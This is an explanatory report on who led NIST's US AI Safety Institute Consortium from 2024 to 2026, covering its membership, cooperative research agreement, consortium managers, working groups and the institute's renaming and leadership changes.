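# Who led the US AI Safety Institute Consortium at NIST, 2024–2025

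## What the consortium was and how it was set up

The US AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) was a group of companies, universities, civil-society organisations and government bodies that worked with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on measuring and reducing the risks of artificial intelligence. Elizabeth Kelly directed the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that housed the consortium. Two NIST officials, Kathleen "Kamie" Roberts and Jacob Taylor, managed the consortium itself, and steering committees of NIST staff and selected members guided its five working groups.

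### NIST, the institute and the idea of a consortium

NIST is the measurement and standards agency within the US Department of Commerce. It develops test methods, reference materials and technical guidance, which companies are mostly free to use or ignore. Its main work on AI before the consortium was the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023.

President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, added a good deal to this workload. It required NIST to write guidance on red-teaming (testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm), authenticating digital content, and the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images and other material. The due dates ran from June 2024 to January 2025, according to *AI Innovation Lab* (Tabassi, 2024), a slide deck by NIST's chief AI adviser, Elham Tabassi.

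The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the institute on 1 November 2023, two days after the order. It gave the institute the job of leading the government's work on AI safety, above all evaluating the most advanced models (*At the Direction of President Biden*, 2023).

A NIST research consortium is a group of outside organisations that agree to work with the agency on a shared technical problem. It is usually set up under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract that lets a federal laboratory do joint research with outside partners. Under the general rules in NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009), the agency can contribute staff, facilities and equipment but cannot give its partners money, while the partners can contribute all of these as well as money. NIST had set up many such consortia before it turned to AI. Its list of past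 and present CRADA consortia includes ones on sprinkler systems, the seams of rubber roofs, mouse cell lines and the security of wireless infusion pumps.

NIST officials explained why they wanted a consortium for AI at a public workshop on 17 November 2023. *A USAISI Workshop*, the slides by Tabassi and Taylor, describes NIST consortia as partnerships for "pre-competitive" challenges, meaning problems that rival firms share before they compete on products. Taylor, then NIST's senior adviser for critical and emerging technologies, offered four biological consortia as models. One, Genome in a Bottle, supplies authoritative descriptions of benchmark human genomes. For AI, he wanted a shared space for difficult conversations and joint research, open where possible, with public, private and international partners. They would align their guidance on red-teaming and evaluating model capabilities,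 set up test environments, and lay the groundwork for standards.

NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said in her prepared remarks that morning, "No one organization knows the 'answer.'" She added that the solution could not be secret, because people come to trust a technology through open knowledge of its safety. NIST published the remarks as *U.S. AI Safety Institute (USAISI) Workshop on Collaboration*.

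NIST wrote in its founding notice that it also meant to use the consortium's extra resources to meet the demands of the executive order. When the consortium launched, VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium* described the institute's funding as unclear. A bipartisan group of senators had asked for $10 million in January 2024, but the fate of the request was still unknown. Members who brought their own researchers, models and computing power would have helped considerably.

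Voluntary guidance also has little effect unless companies adopt it. At the launch, in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Press Briefing*, Locascio argued that the agency's open way of working increases buy-in, so that more organisations put the guidance into practice. So companies helped to prepare guidance that they would later choose to follow or ignore.

### From the first notice to the launch

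Recruitment began on 2 November 2023, the day after the department announced the institute. NIST published a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of official notices, and invited any organisation that could contribute expertise, products, data or models. Applicants sent a letter of interest stating the role they wanted, the expertise they would bring and the products, data or services they would use. In that notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the agency gave the consortium nine tasks:

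- guidelines, tools and methods to help industry standards develop;
- guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, especially harmful ones;
- ways to build secure development practices into generative AI;
- test environments;
- methods for red-teaming and for machine learning that protects privacy;
- tools for authenticating digital content;
- criteria for the skills AI workers need;
- research on how people understand and use AI;
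- guidance on how the various organisations involved in an AI system's life depend on one another.

NIST said it would select among complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis, so membership is weak evidence that NIST rated an organisation above the applicants it left out.

In a press release the same day, NIST (2023) called the consortium a "core element" of the institute and asked for letters by 2 December. The Federal Register notice, however, said that NIST would accept letters on an ongoing basis and that joint work would start once enough suitable partners had signed up, but no earlier than 4 December.

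The workshop took place on 17 November, in the middle of this recruitment, and ran for three and a half hours in the Commerce Department's auditorium in Washington and online. Don Graves, the Deputy Secretary of Commerce, opened it by describing the administration's approach as a combination of voluntary commitments with better standards and evaluation (NIST, 2023). Tabassi was then scheduled to moderate a panel with Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, Ali Farhadi of the Allen Institute for AI and Ramayya Krishnan of Carnegie Mellon University, according to the agenda in NIST's *A USAISI Workshop* (2023). All three organisations later joined the consortium.

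The rest of the morning covered the consortium's working groups and the data, models and computing power it would need. Roberts, who was managing NIST's work under the executive order, and Reva Schwartz, a NIST research scientist, had slides proposing four working groups; the consortium eventually had five. Taylor and Roberts, the two future Consortium Managers, were presenting the project in public nearly three months before the institute had a director.

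NIST received more than 600 letters of interest in the consortium between 2 November 2023 and 15 January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023).

On 7 February 2024, Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo named Kelly as the institute's director and Tabassi as its chief technology officer (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). The next day she announced the consortium, which had more than 200 members. The department placed it under the institute and called it the largest collection of test and evaluation teams yet assembled, but offered no comparison to support that claim (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*).

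It was less clear what those teams would do. A week later, the law firm Mintz noted in *Commerce Department Launches Cross-Sector Consortium on AI Safety* (2024) that NIST had not yet announced any concrete projects. Mintz expected the consortium to play a significant part in carrying out the executive order, but thought it was too early to say which tasks it would handle and which would go to other bodies.

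### Who joined

The first member list, which NIST published in February 2024, has 224 names, not counting a duplicate entry for the non-profit Humane Intelligence. That is a little over a third of the number of letters NIST had received. Five members were provisional, including Stability AI, Thomson Reuters and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions.

Slightly more than half of the listed members, about 120, were companies. Just over 60 were non-profit organisations, and 38 were universities, colleges or their research centres. The split between companies and non-profits is approximate, because an organisation's legal form is not always clear from its name. Only three members were government bodies: one federal agency and two state technology offices.

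| Kind of member | Examples from the February 2024 list |
|---|---|
| Developers of advanced AI models | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Chipmakers and other technology firms | AMD, Intel, NVIDIA, Adobe, IBM, Salesforce |
| Banks and payment companies | Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, Visa |
| Consultancies, auditors and law firms | Accenture, Deloitte, KPMG, DLA Piper |
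| Companies in other industries | BP, Deere & Company, Northrop Grumman, Pfizer |
| Universities and their centres | Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Princeton, three Stanford centres under one entry |
| AI safety research groups | Apollo Research, Center for AI Safety, METR, Redwood Research |
| Civil-rights, privacy and labour groups | AFL-CIO Technology Institute, Electronic Privacy Information Center, National Fair Housing Alliance, UnidosUS |
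| Trade and professional associations | BSA, Frontier Model Forum, IEEE, National Retail Federation |
| Government bodies | Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, California's Department of Technology, Kansas's Office of Information Technology Services |

The consortium's membership was much broader than the famous names that dominated news coverage. Reuters' *US says leading AI companies join safety consortium to address risks* (2024) opened its list with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, but members also included the New York Public Library and Beck's Superior Hybrids, a seed company. Many members used AI, audited it or worried about its effects on particular groups of people, but did not build large models.

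Membership grew quickly in the first months and then levelled off. Tabassi gave a figure of more than 280 on 11 June 2024, and the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) still gave "approximately 280" that October. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* (2024) put the total at more than 290 by 7 December 2024, when members gathered at the University of Maryland for their first in-person meeting. NIST was not taking new members then and expected to reopen applications in 2025, but its call for new members came on 29 May 2026, when it also renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium. Membership has fallen since its peak, and the list NIST updated on 20 October 2026 has about 190 entries.

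### What members gave and received

Every ordinary member signed the same cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). Organisations that could not legally sign one could ask to take part under a separate agreement, which NIST could refuse. The CRADA set a fee of $1,000 a year and required each member to take part in at least one working group. The fee was trivial for a bank or a chipmaker, and even a small non-profit could probably afford it, but the staff time was a greater burden.

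NIST mainly wanted members to bring technical expertise, which it defined broadly. The founding notice lists red-teaming, AI metrology (the science of measuring AI systems), psychometrics, economic analysis and workforce skills. Members could also supply models, data or products, support the consortium's infrastructure, or host researchers and workshops.

As a member, NVIDIA planned to contribute computing resources, its practices for managing risk and making models more transparent, and its open-source safety and red-teaming tools, according to The Fast Mode's *NVIDIA Joins Newly Launched Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*. The University of South Dakota, which was not on the February list, planned to have KC Santosh, the chair of its computer science department, work on risk management, synthetic content, red-teaming, and safety and security, according to the university's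 *USD Announces Participation in Department of Commerce Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*.

In return, members got a place in the working groups and a chance to influence NIST's draft guidance. They got no money, and NIST warned applicants that it might not use everything they offered. They also didn't get the commercial rights that often make a CRADA attractive. Under NIST's general rules, each partner may own what its employees invent and has the first option to license inventions that NIST's researchers make in the project. The consortium's CRADA instead dedicated results to the public domain, so anyone could use them, including competitors who had not joined. This fitted Locascio's argument for open knowledge, but it also gave companies a reason to keep their most valuable methods out of the shared work.

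### The limits of its remit

The consortium had no power to make binding rules. The nine tasks in its founding notice consist of guidance, tools, test environments and research, although Raimondo's remarks at the launch about setting safety standards can sound like regulation. The government used other means when it compelled AI companies to act in this period. For instance, the Commerce Department used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government place demands on private industry, to require developers of the most powerful systems to report the results of their safety tests to the department.

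Much of the testing of advanced models also took place outside the consortium. Article 4.6 of the CRADA excluded tests of specific models from the consortium's work if they might raise national security concerns. In her June 2024 slides, which NIST published with Tabassi's, Kelly described direct testing of frontier models (the most capable ones available) as the institute's job, with the consortium in a supporting role. The institute would focus first on capabilities that could threaten national security.

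The institute arranged access to unreleased models separately with each company. In August 2024, AIwire (2024) reported the institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on research, testing and evaluation, and by October the institute had begun testing new models before their release. Both companies also belonged to the consortium, so each had two separate contracts with the institute. The Consortium Managers' authority came from the CRADA that all members shared and did not extend to the agreements under which the institute examined unreleased models.

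## Who had authority over the consortium

The CRADA that members signed gave the final say to a Consortium Manager and named two people to that role, Kathleen "Kamie" Roberts and Jacob Taylor. Elizabeth Kelly directed the institute, which the consortium belonged to. She certainly had influence over the consortium, but no public document states what she could order it to do.

### The institute's director and its chief technology officer

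Kelly came to NIST from the White House, where she was special assistant to the president for economic policy. An administration official told TIME that she had worked on Biden's executive order on AI from the beginning. Earlier, she had served in the Obama administration, worked in banking, and helped build a start-up from its first funding to its sale.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elham Tabassi chief technology officer on the same day. Tabassi had the technical background. She had been associate director for emerging technologies in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, where Roberts also worked.

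According to her NIST staff page, *Elizabeth Kelly*, Kelly was responsible for "executive leadership, management, and oversight" of the institute and for coordinating it with other AI work across the government. Tabassi was to lead the institute's main technical programmes, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Leadership at U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). *NIST Introduces the Leaders of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), a client note from the law firm Husch Blackwell, covered both the appointments and the consortium but mentioned no role for either woman in running the consortium.

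In an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, on 31 July 2024, Kelly said the consortium's range of members let the institute draw on expertise in fields such as health care and financial services. She wanted the members to help improve the institute's evaluations and guidance, and to get the wider community to adopt the results, "because that's really why we exist" (CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024)).

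Kelly also said that "we just launched task forces" on questions such as biosecurity, safeguards, and use of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. This is the best public evidence that the institute's leadership helped organise the consortium's work. It isn't conclusive, because "we" could mean the institute or NIST as a whole, and she did not say who had chosen the subjects.

### What the agreement gave the Consortium Managers

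Appendix A of NIST's 15 December 2023 template for the CRADA names Roberts and Taylor as NIST's principal investigators, responsible for NIST's side of the joint research. It also names them as Consortium Managers, responsible for the consortium and its research plan.

Four articles set out who could decide what:

| Article | Who holds the power | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | NIST | Supervise the consortium |
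| 3.6 | Consortium Manager | Revise the subjects of the working groups and assign members to them |
| 3.7 | Consortium Manager | Make the final decision in all matters |
| 6.1 | NIST | Propose identical amendments to every member's agreement, and end the agreement of a member that does not sign |

Article 3.6 matters most for everyday work. Applicants had stated the role they wanted in their letters of interest to NIST, but the article let the manager place them in a different group or change what a group studied. Steering committees guided the groups, but Article 3.7, as worded, let the manager overrule the committees too.

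This authority covered only the consortium's joint work. Roberts could have moved OpenAI to another working group, for instance, but could not have used the CRADA to make the company change a model.

Article 6.1 also gave NIST leverage, because a member that refused an amendment risked losing its place. The amendments had to be identical, so a large company could not use them to negotiate special terms. NIST used amendments in 2026, when it renamed the consortium and widened its scope. In May, it announced that existing members did not have to reapply but had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. Its Technology Partnerships Office sent drafts to all the original members whose agreements were still active, according to the *AI Consortium FAQs*. One new term limits members' public statements about the consortium to a short approved text.

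Taylor's slides for the November 2023 workshop linked to an existing consortium CRADA as an example of the agreement. It came from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, a NIST centre that works with companies on practical security problems (Tabassi and Taylor). So the manager's strong position may reflect NIST's usual way of running consortia more than any decision about AI.

### Roberts and Taylor

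Roberts has spent her whole career at NIST, including six years on loan to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. There she was deputy director and then, from August 2018 to October 2023, director of the office that coordinates federal research on networking and information technology (NITRD's *Kamie Roberts*). The NITRD programme helps set priorities for more than $10 billion of federal research and development. Her work there was good preparation for such a large consortium, since much of both jobs is getting separate organizations to agree on a plan.

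Back at NIST, Roberts managed the agency's work under the executive order. According to her workshop slides with Reva Schwartz, the working groups would share information, carry out joint research and evaluate test systems. Their products would include guidelines, benchmarks and test environments. With Jesse Dunietz and Mark Latonero, Roberts later wrote *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*, which the executive order had required NIST to produce.

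Her permanent post was in the Information Technology Laboratory, where she is associate director of the Office of Government and Industrial Liaison, according to her NIST staff page, *Kamie Roberts* (2019, last updated September 2025).

Taylor is a quantum physicist who started his research group at NIST in 2009. From 2017 to 2020 he worked at the White House, where he founded the office that coordinates federal quantum research. He also helped create a consortium that provided computing power for COVID-19 research, according to his NIST staff page, *Jacob Taylor*.

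As a senior adviser at NIST in November 2023, he did much of the public explaining. When NIST called for members on 2 November, he said he wanted the institute to be "highly interactive" because the technology was emerging quickly (NIST). Two weeks later, at the workshop, he presented the consortium as one of the institute's three pillars, alongside research and implementation. The consortium's goal was to "drive work and oversee research collaboration with partners".

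The Tech Policy Press contributor biography *Jake Taylor* credits Taylor with establishing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the name the institute took in June 2025. Contributors often supply such biographies themselves, and many other people helped create the institute, but Taylor's early work presenting it to the public gives the claim some basis.

It is unclear how Roberts and Taylor divided the manager's job. Roberts had the background in administration and Taylor had made the scientific case, so they may have split the work along those lines, but this is a guess.

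Neither of them joined the institute's executive team. When Raimondo expanded the team in April 2024, she named Paul Christiano head of AI safety, Latonero head of international engagement, Adam Russell chief vision officer, Mara Campbell acting chief operating officer and chief of staff, and Rob Reich senior adviser (NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Of these five, Latonero had a formal link to the consortium, because the CRADA also lists him on NIST's project team.

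### How far Kelly's authority reached

In the CRADA template, NIST gave the final say to the Consortium Manager, though it could have given it to the institute's director without knowing who that would be. The template also does not name Kelly, but this proves little, because Raimondo appointed her almost eight weeks after its date.

However, the CRADA is a contract between NIST and each member. It specifies whose decision a member must accept, but not who reports to whom inside NIST. A manager can make final decisions that bind members and still report to a superior.

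Kelly was arguably the consortium managers' superior. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the consortium would be "housed under" the institute, and Kelly's job included oversight of the institute, so she could presumably set priorities for the consortium and expect the managers to follow them. The main evidence against this is that Roberts's post was in the Information Technology Laboratory, and no public source says that she reported to Kelly for her work on the consortium.

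Kelly and Tabassi both gave presentations to NIST's advisory committee on 11 June 2024, and their slides make it less clear who had authority over the consortium. Tabassi presented the AI Innovation Lab, a separate NIST unit that works on AI measurement, evaluation programmes and standards. She appeared as NIST's chief AI adviser, with no mention of her post at the institute. One of her slides covered the consortium and listed its five working groups, which would "sustain, scale, and implement" parts of the executive order (Tabassi). Kelly's slides covered the institute and mentioned the consortium under "Our team", as a group that supported the institute. They did not list the working groups.

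Four months after the launch, the Innovation Lab presented the consortium's working groups as part of its own account of NIST's AI work, while the institute presented the consortium as a source of help. This is decent evidence that the two units shared the consortium, but it doesn't show that Tabassi ran the working groups. The two women were addressing the same committee on the same day and may have divided the material to avoid repeating each other. Two of Tabassi's other slides list project teams, each with a named lead, but her slide on the consortium names nobody.

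Later documents also suggest that the Innovation Lab and the institute shared the consortium. In October 2024, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, described them as two of the agency's three "pillars" for AI. She put the consortium under neither and listed it on a separate slide with NIST's other public-private partnerships (*Intersections of AI Work at NIST* (2024)). After the members' meeting that December, NIST wrote that the consortium worked closely with experts from both units. The announcement quoted Locascio and named no head of the consortium.

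A table in NIST's *Technology Partnerships Office Yearbook* for the 2024 financial year, which ended that September, puts the consortium in yet another place, under the Information Technology Laboratory, with Roberts as principal investigator. That entry may reflect only where Roberts worked, because the table has a column for laboratories but none for bodies such as the institute. The table also shows how unusual her job was, as NIST signed 297 agreements for the AI consortium that year, compared with 109 for the other 17 consortia combined.

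The evidence suggests that Roberts and Taylor had formal control over the consortium's members and working groups, while Kelly probably had a large say in what the institute wanted from them. Under the CRADA, she would have gone through the managers to change a working group's subject. There is no public record of a disagreement between the director and a manager that would show who prevailed.

### Who stayed in the role

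Roberts appears to have remained Consortium Manager through 2024 and into 2025. The yearbook names her in the role for the 2024 financial year, and her staff page still gave her the title when NIST updated it on 16 September 2025, seven months after Kelly had left the institute (Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025)). NIST may have updated only other parts of the page that day, so the date doesn't prove that she still held the role. But the page also gives the membership as more than 290, the figure NIST gave in December 2024, so the sentence about her role probably dates from late 2024 or after.

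Taylor's role is harder to determine. The yearbook does not mention him in connection with the consortium, but it lists only one principal investigator per consortium, so his absence does not show that he had stepped down. By 29 May 2025 his staff page listed him as an associate, NIST's term for people who work with the agency without being federal employees. The biography on that page omits the consortium, but it also omits his post as senior adviser, so it may be out of date. In March 2026 Axiomatic AI, a company that builds AI for science and engineering, described him as its chief executive and a former NIST adviser, but did not say when he had left NIST.

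No public source names a successor to either of them. In its July 2026 answers to members' questions, NIST tells organisations to contact "the NIST Consortium Manager", in the singular, to add or remove people from their agreements, but it does not name the manager.

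## The working groups and who guided them

A steering committee guided each of the consortium's five working groups. It consisted of staff from NIST's project team and members whom those staff selected. The CRADA did not provide for chairs, and NIST does not appear to have publicly named a lead for any group. But several people at NIST led work on the same subjects, and some of them may also have led a group.

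### From four proposed groups to five

When Roberts and Schwartz proposed four groups at the November 2023 workshop, they gave each one a short list of topics. These are in the slides they shared with Tabassi and Taylor:

- **Generative AI:** its risks and capabilities.
- **Synthetic content:** deepfakes, and ways to authenticate, detect and label material that AI has generated or significantly altered.
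- **Evaluating AI capabilities:** red-teaming and other test methods, including tests before a system's release and monitoring afterwards.
- **Society and technology:** standards, and ways to put NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into practice.

NIST's CRADA template, dated four weeks after the workshop, lists five working groups. NIST kept the synthetic content group, narrowed the generative AI group to risk management, and split red-teaming and capability evaluations into separate groups. It added a group on safety and security and dropped the one on society and technology. Husch Blackwell wrote that NIST had based the five groups on the workshop, but the changes also brought them closer to President Biden's executive order. At the launch, the U.S. Department of Commerce tied the consortium's work to the order's priority actions.

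The table lists each group's main tasks and the deadline for the corresponding duty. Most of the dates come from Tabassi's June 2024 slides.

| Working group | Main tasks | Due date under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management for generative AI | Write a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI | 26 July 2024 |
| Synthetic content | Study ways to authenticate, label and detect AI-made material, and to stop AI producing child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Report by 26 June 2024; guidance by 24 December 2024 |
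| Capability evaluations | Create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, especially harmful ones; help provide test environments | 26 July 2024 |
| Red-teaming | Write guidelines for developers who red-team their models | 26 July 2024 |
| Safety and security | Write guidelines for managing the safety and security of dual-use foundation models | 26 July 2024, as part of the red-teaming duty |

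A dual-use foundation model is a powerful general-purpose model that could also do serious harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

When NIST dropped the society and technology group, research on how people understand and use AI no longer had an obvious place in the working groups, and neither did criteria for the skills AI workers need. The founding notice had included both. The loss may have been smaller than the group's name suggests, because its slide listed only standards and the framework, and work on the framework fitted easily into the group on generative AI risk.

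The tasks followed the order so closely that the White House had settled much of the groups' agenda before any member joined. The steering committees could influence how a group worked more than what it worked on.

### How a steering committee worked

If a small research organisation wanted the red-teaming group to study attacks on AI agents, which carry out tasks such as buying goods online, its representative would raise the idea with the steering committee. The committee would discuss whether the question fitted the group's task, which members had the skills and test systems for it, and what other work it might delay.

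The Consortium Manager, who had the final say under the CRADA, could then approve the study, turn it down, or give it to the safety and security group instead. If the red-teaming group lacked the right people, the manager could also assign more members to it.

The proposal would probably have to be about red-teaming methods. If the organisation instead wanted to test whether a particular company's model could help someone make a biological weapon, the CRADA might well keep the work out of the consortium, because it excludes tests that raise national security concerns.

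This arrangement gave members unequal influence. NIST's staff chose which members joined a committee, so a representative without a seat had to persuade the people who had one. No list of the committees' members appears to be public, so outsiders can't check whether, for example, the large AI developers held more seats than the civil-rights groups.

Joining a working group was much easier than joining its committee. People from the Generative AI Commons, a community within the open-source organisation LF AI & Data Foundation, joined all five groups.

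The consortium had about 280 members in mid-2024, and each had to join at least one working group, so the groups averaged at least 56 members. A group of that size would likely need someone to call meetings and set agendas. Each one probably had an informal lead, most likely at NIST, even though the CRADA did not create that role.

### Who might have led a group

The NIST project team in Appendix A of the CRADA is the best place to start looking for the working group leads. Its members included Roberts, Taylor and Latonero. Project staff could serve on the steering committees, but membership in the team isn't evidence that someone led a group.

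Bilva Chandra is the strongest candidate for leader of the synthetic content group. According to her International Journalism Festival speaker page, she led the institute's "synthetic media workstream" before moving to Google DeepMind. She is also the first-named author of NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), which covers the same subjects as the working group's tasks. She may well have led the group too, since the consortium belonged to the institute, but her biography does not mention the consortium, and the institute also did its own work on synthetic content.

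The evidence that Reva Schwartz and Yooyoung Lee guided working groups is weaker. Tabassi's June 2024 slides list each of them as a team lead, Schwartz with eleven colleagues and Lee with five. The text of the slides does not connect either team with a working group, and the teams look too small to be one. They consisted largely of federal employees, associates and students.

A more likely explanation is that the two women led evaluation programmes in NIST's AI Innovation Lab. Tabassi's timeline includes a generative AI challenge in April 2024 and a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI in May. Locascio later listed both as the lab's work.

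NIST's biographies of speakers at its September 2024 AI symposium, *Unleashing AI Innovation, Enabling Trust Symposium Speaker Biographies* (2024), describe several other leadership roles. Jesse Dunietz led work on AI standards and international engagement for the lab, Martin Stanley led efforts to get organisations to use the AI Risk Management Framework, and Tabassi led NIST's programme on trustworthy and responsible AI. All three roles overlapped with the consortium's work, but none of the three biographies includes a post in a working group. Speaker biographies often list such posts, so this is modest evidence that none of the three held one.

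Members also announced who would represent them. Danaë Metaxa, a computer scientist who studies how to audit algorithms, represented the University of Pennsylvania, according to Penn Engineering's *Danaë Metaxa to Represent Penn in the U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium*. In her biography for the symposium, Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, listed the consortium among the bodies on which she served. Both were participants, but neither the announcement nor the biography mentions a leading role in a working group.

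Roberts has the best-documented involvement across the groups' subjects. She was an author of the synthetic content report, the companion to the risk management framework, and NIST's plan for global engagement on AI standards. Dunietz was the only other author of all three. Managing the consortium and helping to write guidance on at least two groups' subjects made Roberts well placed to judge the groups' work, but this doesn't show that she led their meetings.

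The consortium also had smaller task forces, and their leads are just as hard to identify. In July 2024, Kelly mentioned task forces on biosecurity, safeguards and the use of the framework, but did not name their leads. In its July 2026 answers to members' questions, NIST wrote that it was restarting the earlier consortium's Chemical and Biological Security Task Group, but named neither a past nor a current lead.

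### What the groups had to show by December 2024

Members presented their work at their first in-person plenary, at the University of Maryland in December 2024. NIST gives the date as 7 December, a Saturday, but its announcement of Thursday 12 December refers to "this week's event". The members more likely met on a weekday between 9 and 12 December, although 7 December could be correct if the announcement appeared a few days later than planned.

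NIST picked out three pieces of work from the meeting:

- **Voluntary reporting.** Members presented findings on how organisations could use a common template to share data and analysis about the risks of generative AI. The template accompanied NIST's Generative AI Profile, the companion to the risk management framework.
- **Chemical and biological misuse.** Members identified ways to improve tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Their findings covered what models can do, how an attacker might use them, and how to design the tests.
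- **Safeguards.** Members assessed the difficulties of preventing deliberate misuse of models that people use as an online service, and suggested next steps.

These subjects closely match the three task forces that Kelly had mentioned five months earlier, so the results probably came from those task forces, with members drawn from one or more of the working groups. NIST gave the three subjects as examples, so the other groups may have presented work too. Nothing in the list is specifically about synthetic content.

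The reporting template may have been the most immediately useful of the three. Autio, Schwartz and colleagues explain in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* that the profile is a voluntary guide for organisations in any sector. It covers twelve kinds of risk, and two companies that follow it could describe their efforts quite differently. A common template would make their reports easier to compare, but only if enough companies chose to fill it in.

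The work on chemical and biological misuse was harder, because a model might answer biology exam questions very well without giving an attacker much practical help. An evaluator has to decide which attackers to worry about and which steps they would find difficult, then test whether the model helps with those steps. Companies, biologists and security researchers each have some of the knowledge this requires, which makes it a sensible subject for a consortium. NIST was also planning to ask the public for information on AI models for chemistry and biology, according to Locascio's October 2024 slides.

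The quality of this work is difficult to judge because NIST's announcement describes the subjects but gives almost none of the conclusions, and no published version of the three pieces appears to be available. The CRADA dedicated the consortium's results to the public domain, which lets people use the results but doesn't give them access.

### Whether the groups shaped NIST's guidance

NIST published a good deal of guidance on the groups' subjects in 2024, but it gave the credit to other bodies. In October, Locascio listed five products that NIST had delivered under the executive order:

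- the Generative AI Profile;
- draft guidelines on preventing misuse of dual-use foundation models;
- Dioptra, open-source software for testing how AI models respond to attacks;
- guidance on reducing threats to the data used to train AI systems;
- the plan for global engagement on AI standards.

She credited all five to the AI Innovation Lab and the institute.

The timing also suggests that the working groups had little to do with the first drafts. NIST says the consortium began work in January 2024. By April, according to Tabassi, NIST had already released drafts of the Generative AI Profile, the synthetic content report, the secure software guidance and the standards plan for public comment. That left only a few months to organise more than 200 members and write four documents with them. Members could still have helped revise the drafts, including by submitting public comments.

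NIST had set up the Generative AI Public Working Group in June 2023, before the institute or the consortium existed. In his slides at the November workshop, Taylor said that experience with this group had informed the approach to the consortium. NIST later credited the group with supporting its assignment on AI evaluation and red-teaming. That assignment covered the subjects of three of the consortium's five groups and included the draft on misuse that NIST released on 26 July 2024.

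The synthetic content report is a useful test of the consortium's influence because NIST published the final version in November 2024, when the working groups had been active for most of a year. The report compares two main approaches. Provenance tracking records where content came from, for example through a hidden watermark or information attached to the file. Detection looks for signs that AI made or changed the content.

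Chandra and colleagues found that both approaches had limits. Researchers had not fully examined how well many of the techniques worked, and most might be years away from widespread use on mobile devices. Labels could mislead people, because an authentic picture shown out of context can still deceive.

The report's acknowledgments credit "the community" and ten people from NIST's staff and guest researchers, but do not mention the consortium. According to the report, it also reflects public feedback and consultations with various stakeholders, who could easily have included consortium members. The missing credit is therefore weak evidence that the synthetic content group contributed nothing, but it leaves the group without a published result that readers can clearly attribute to it.

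## What became of the consortium after the institute was renamed

Under President Donald Trump, the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and changed leaders repeatedly. The consortium kept its old name until 29 May 2026, when it too dropped the word "safety". There is little public evidence of what it did between the two name changes.

### The institute after Kelly

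Soon after returning to office in January 2025, Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, which had given the consortium's working groups most of their tasks. This did not abolish the institute, as Fortune (2025) pointed out. Kelly left in February. That month, Fortune cited reports that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, and concluded that the institute was "effectively done for".

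In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the institute into CAISI. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that CAISI would stay inside the agency and work regularly with the Information Technology Laboratory, where Roberts had her permanent post. CAISI would also be industry's main contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. NIST's short summary of the change did not mention the consortium.

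It is hard to establish who ran the institute over the next year. Some accounts name Conrad Stosz as acting director in 2025, but NIST does not appear to have announced an acting director. Stosz would have been a natural stand-in, since he had become the institute's head of policy in August 2024, according to Kristen Smith (2024), in *OMB's Director of AI Conrad Stosz Moves to NIST*. The dates of a brief tenure attributed to Collin Burns are also unclear. When NIST (2026) presented its AI work to the advisory committee on 27 March 2026, it listed CAISI's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, to introduce the centre. That might mean CAISI had no director at the time, though chiefs of staff often give such presentations.

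The record is clearer from April 2026, when Chris Fall took over. He resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* called the departure abrupt, but a Commerce Department official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department gave CyberScoop no further details.

Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had become NIST's director on 30 June, now also became CAISI's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but does not appear to have done so. The centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses its newest name, adopted in autumn 2026, but lists no director. Raman is therefore the last person publicly known to have held the job.

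In October, the White House reportedly planned to take a larger part in running the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials, all unnamed, would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to co-manage the centre. If so, Fall may have shared his authority from about the time he started. It is not publicly known whether the three officials moved.

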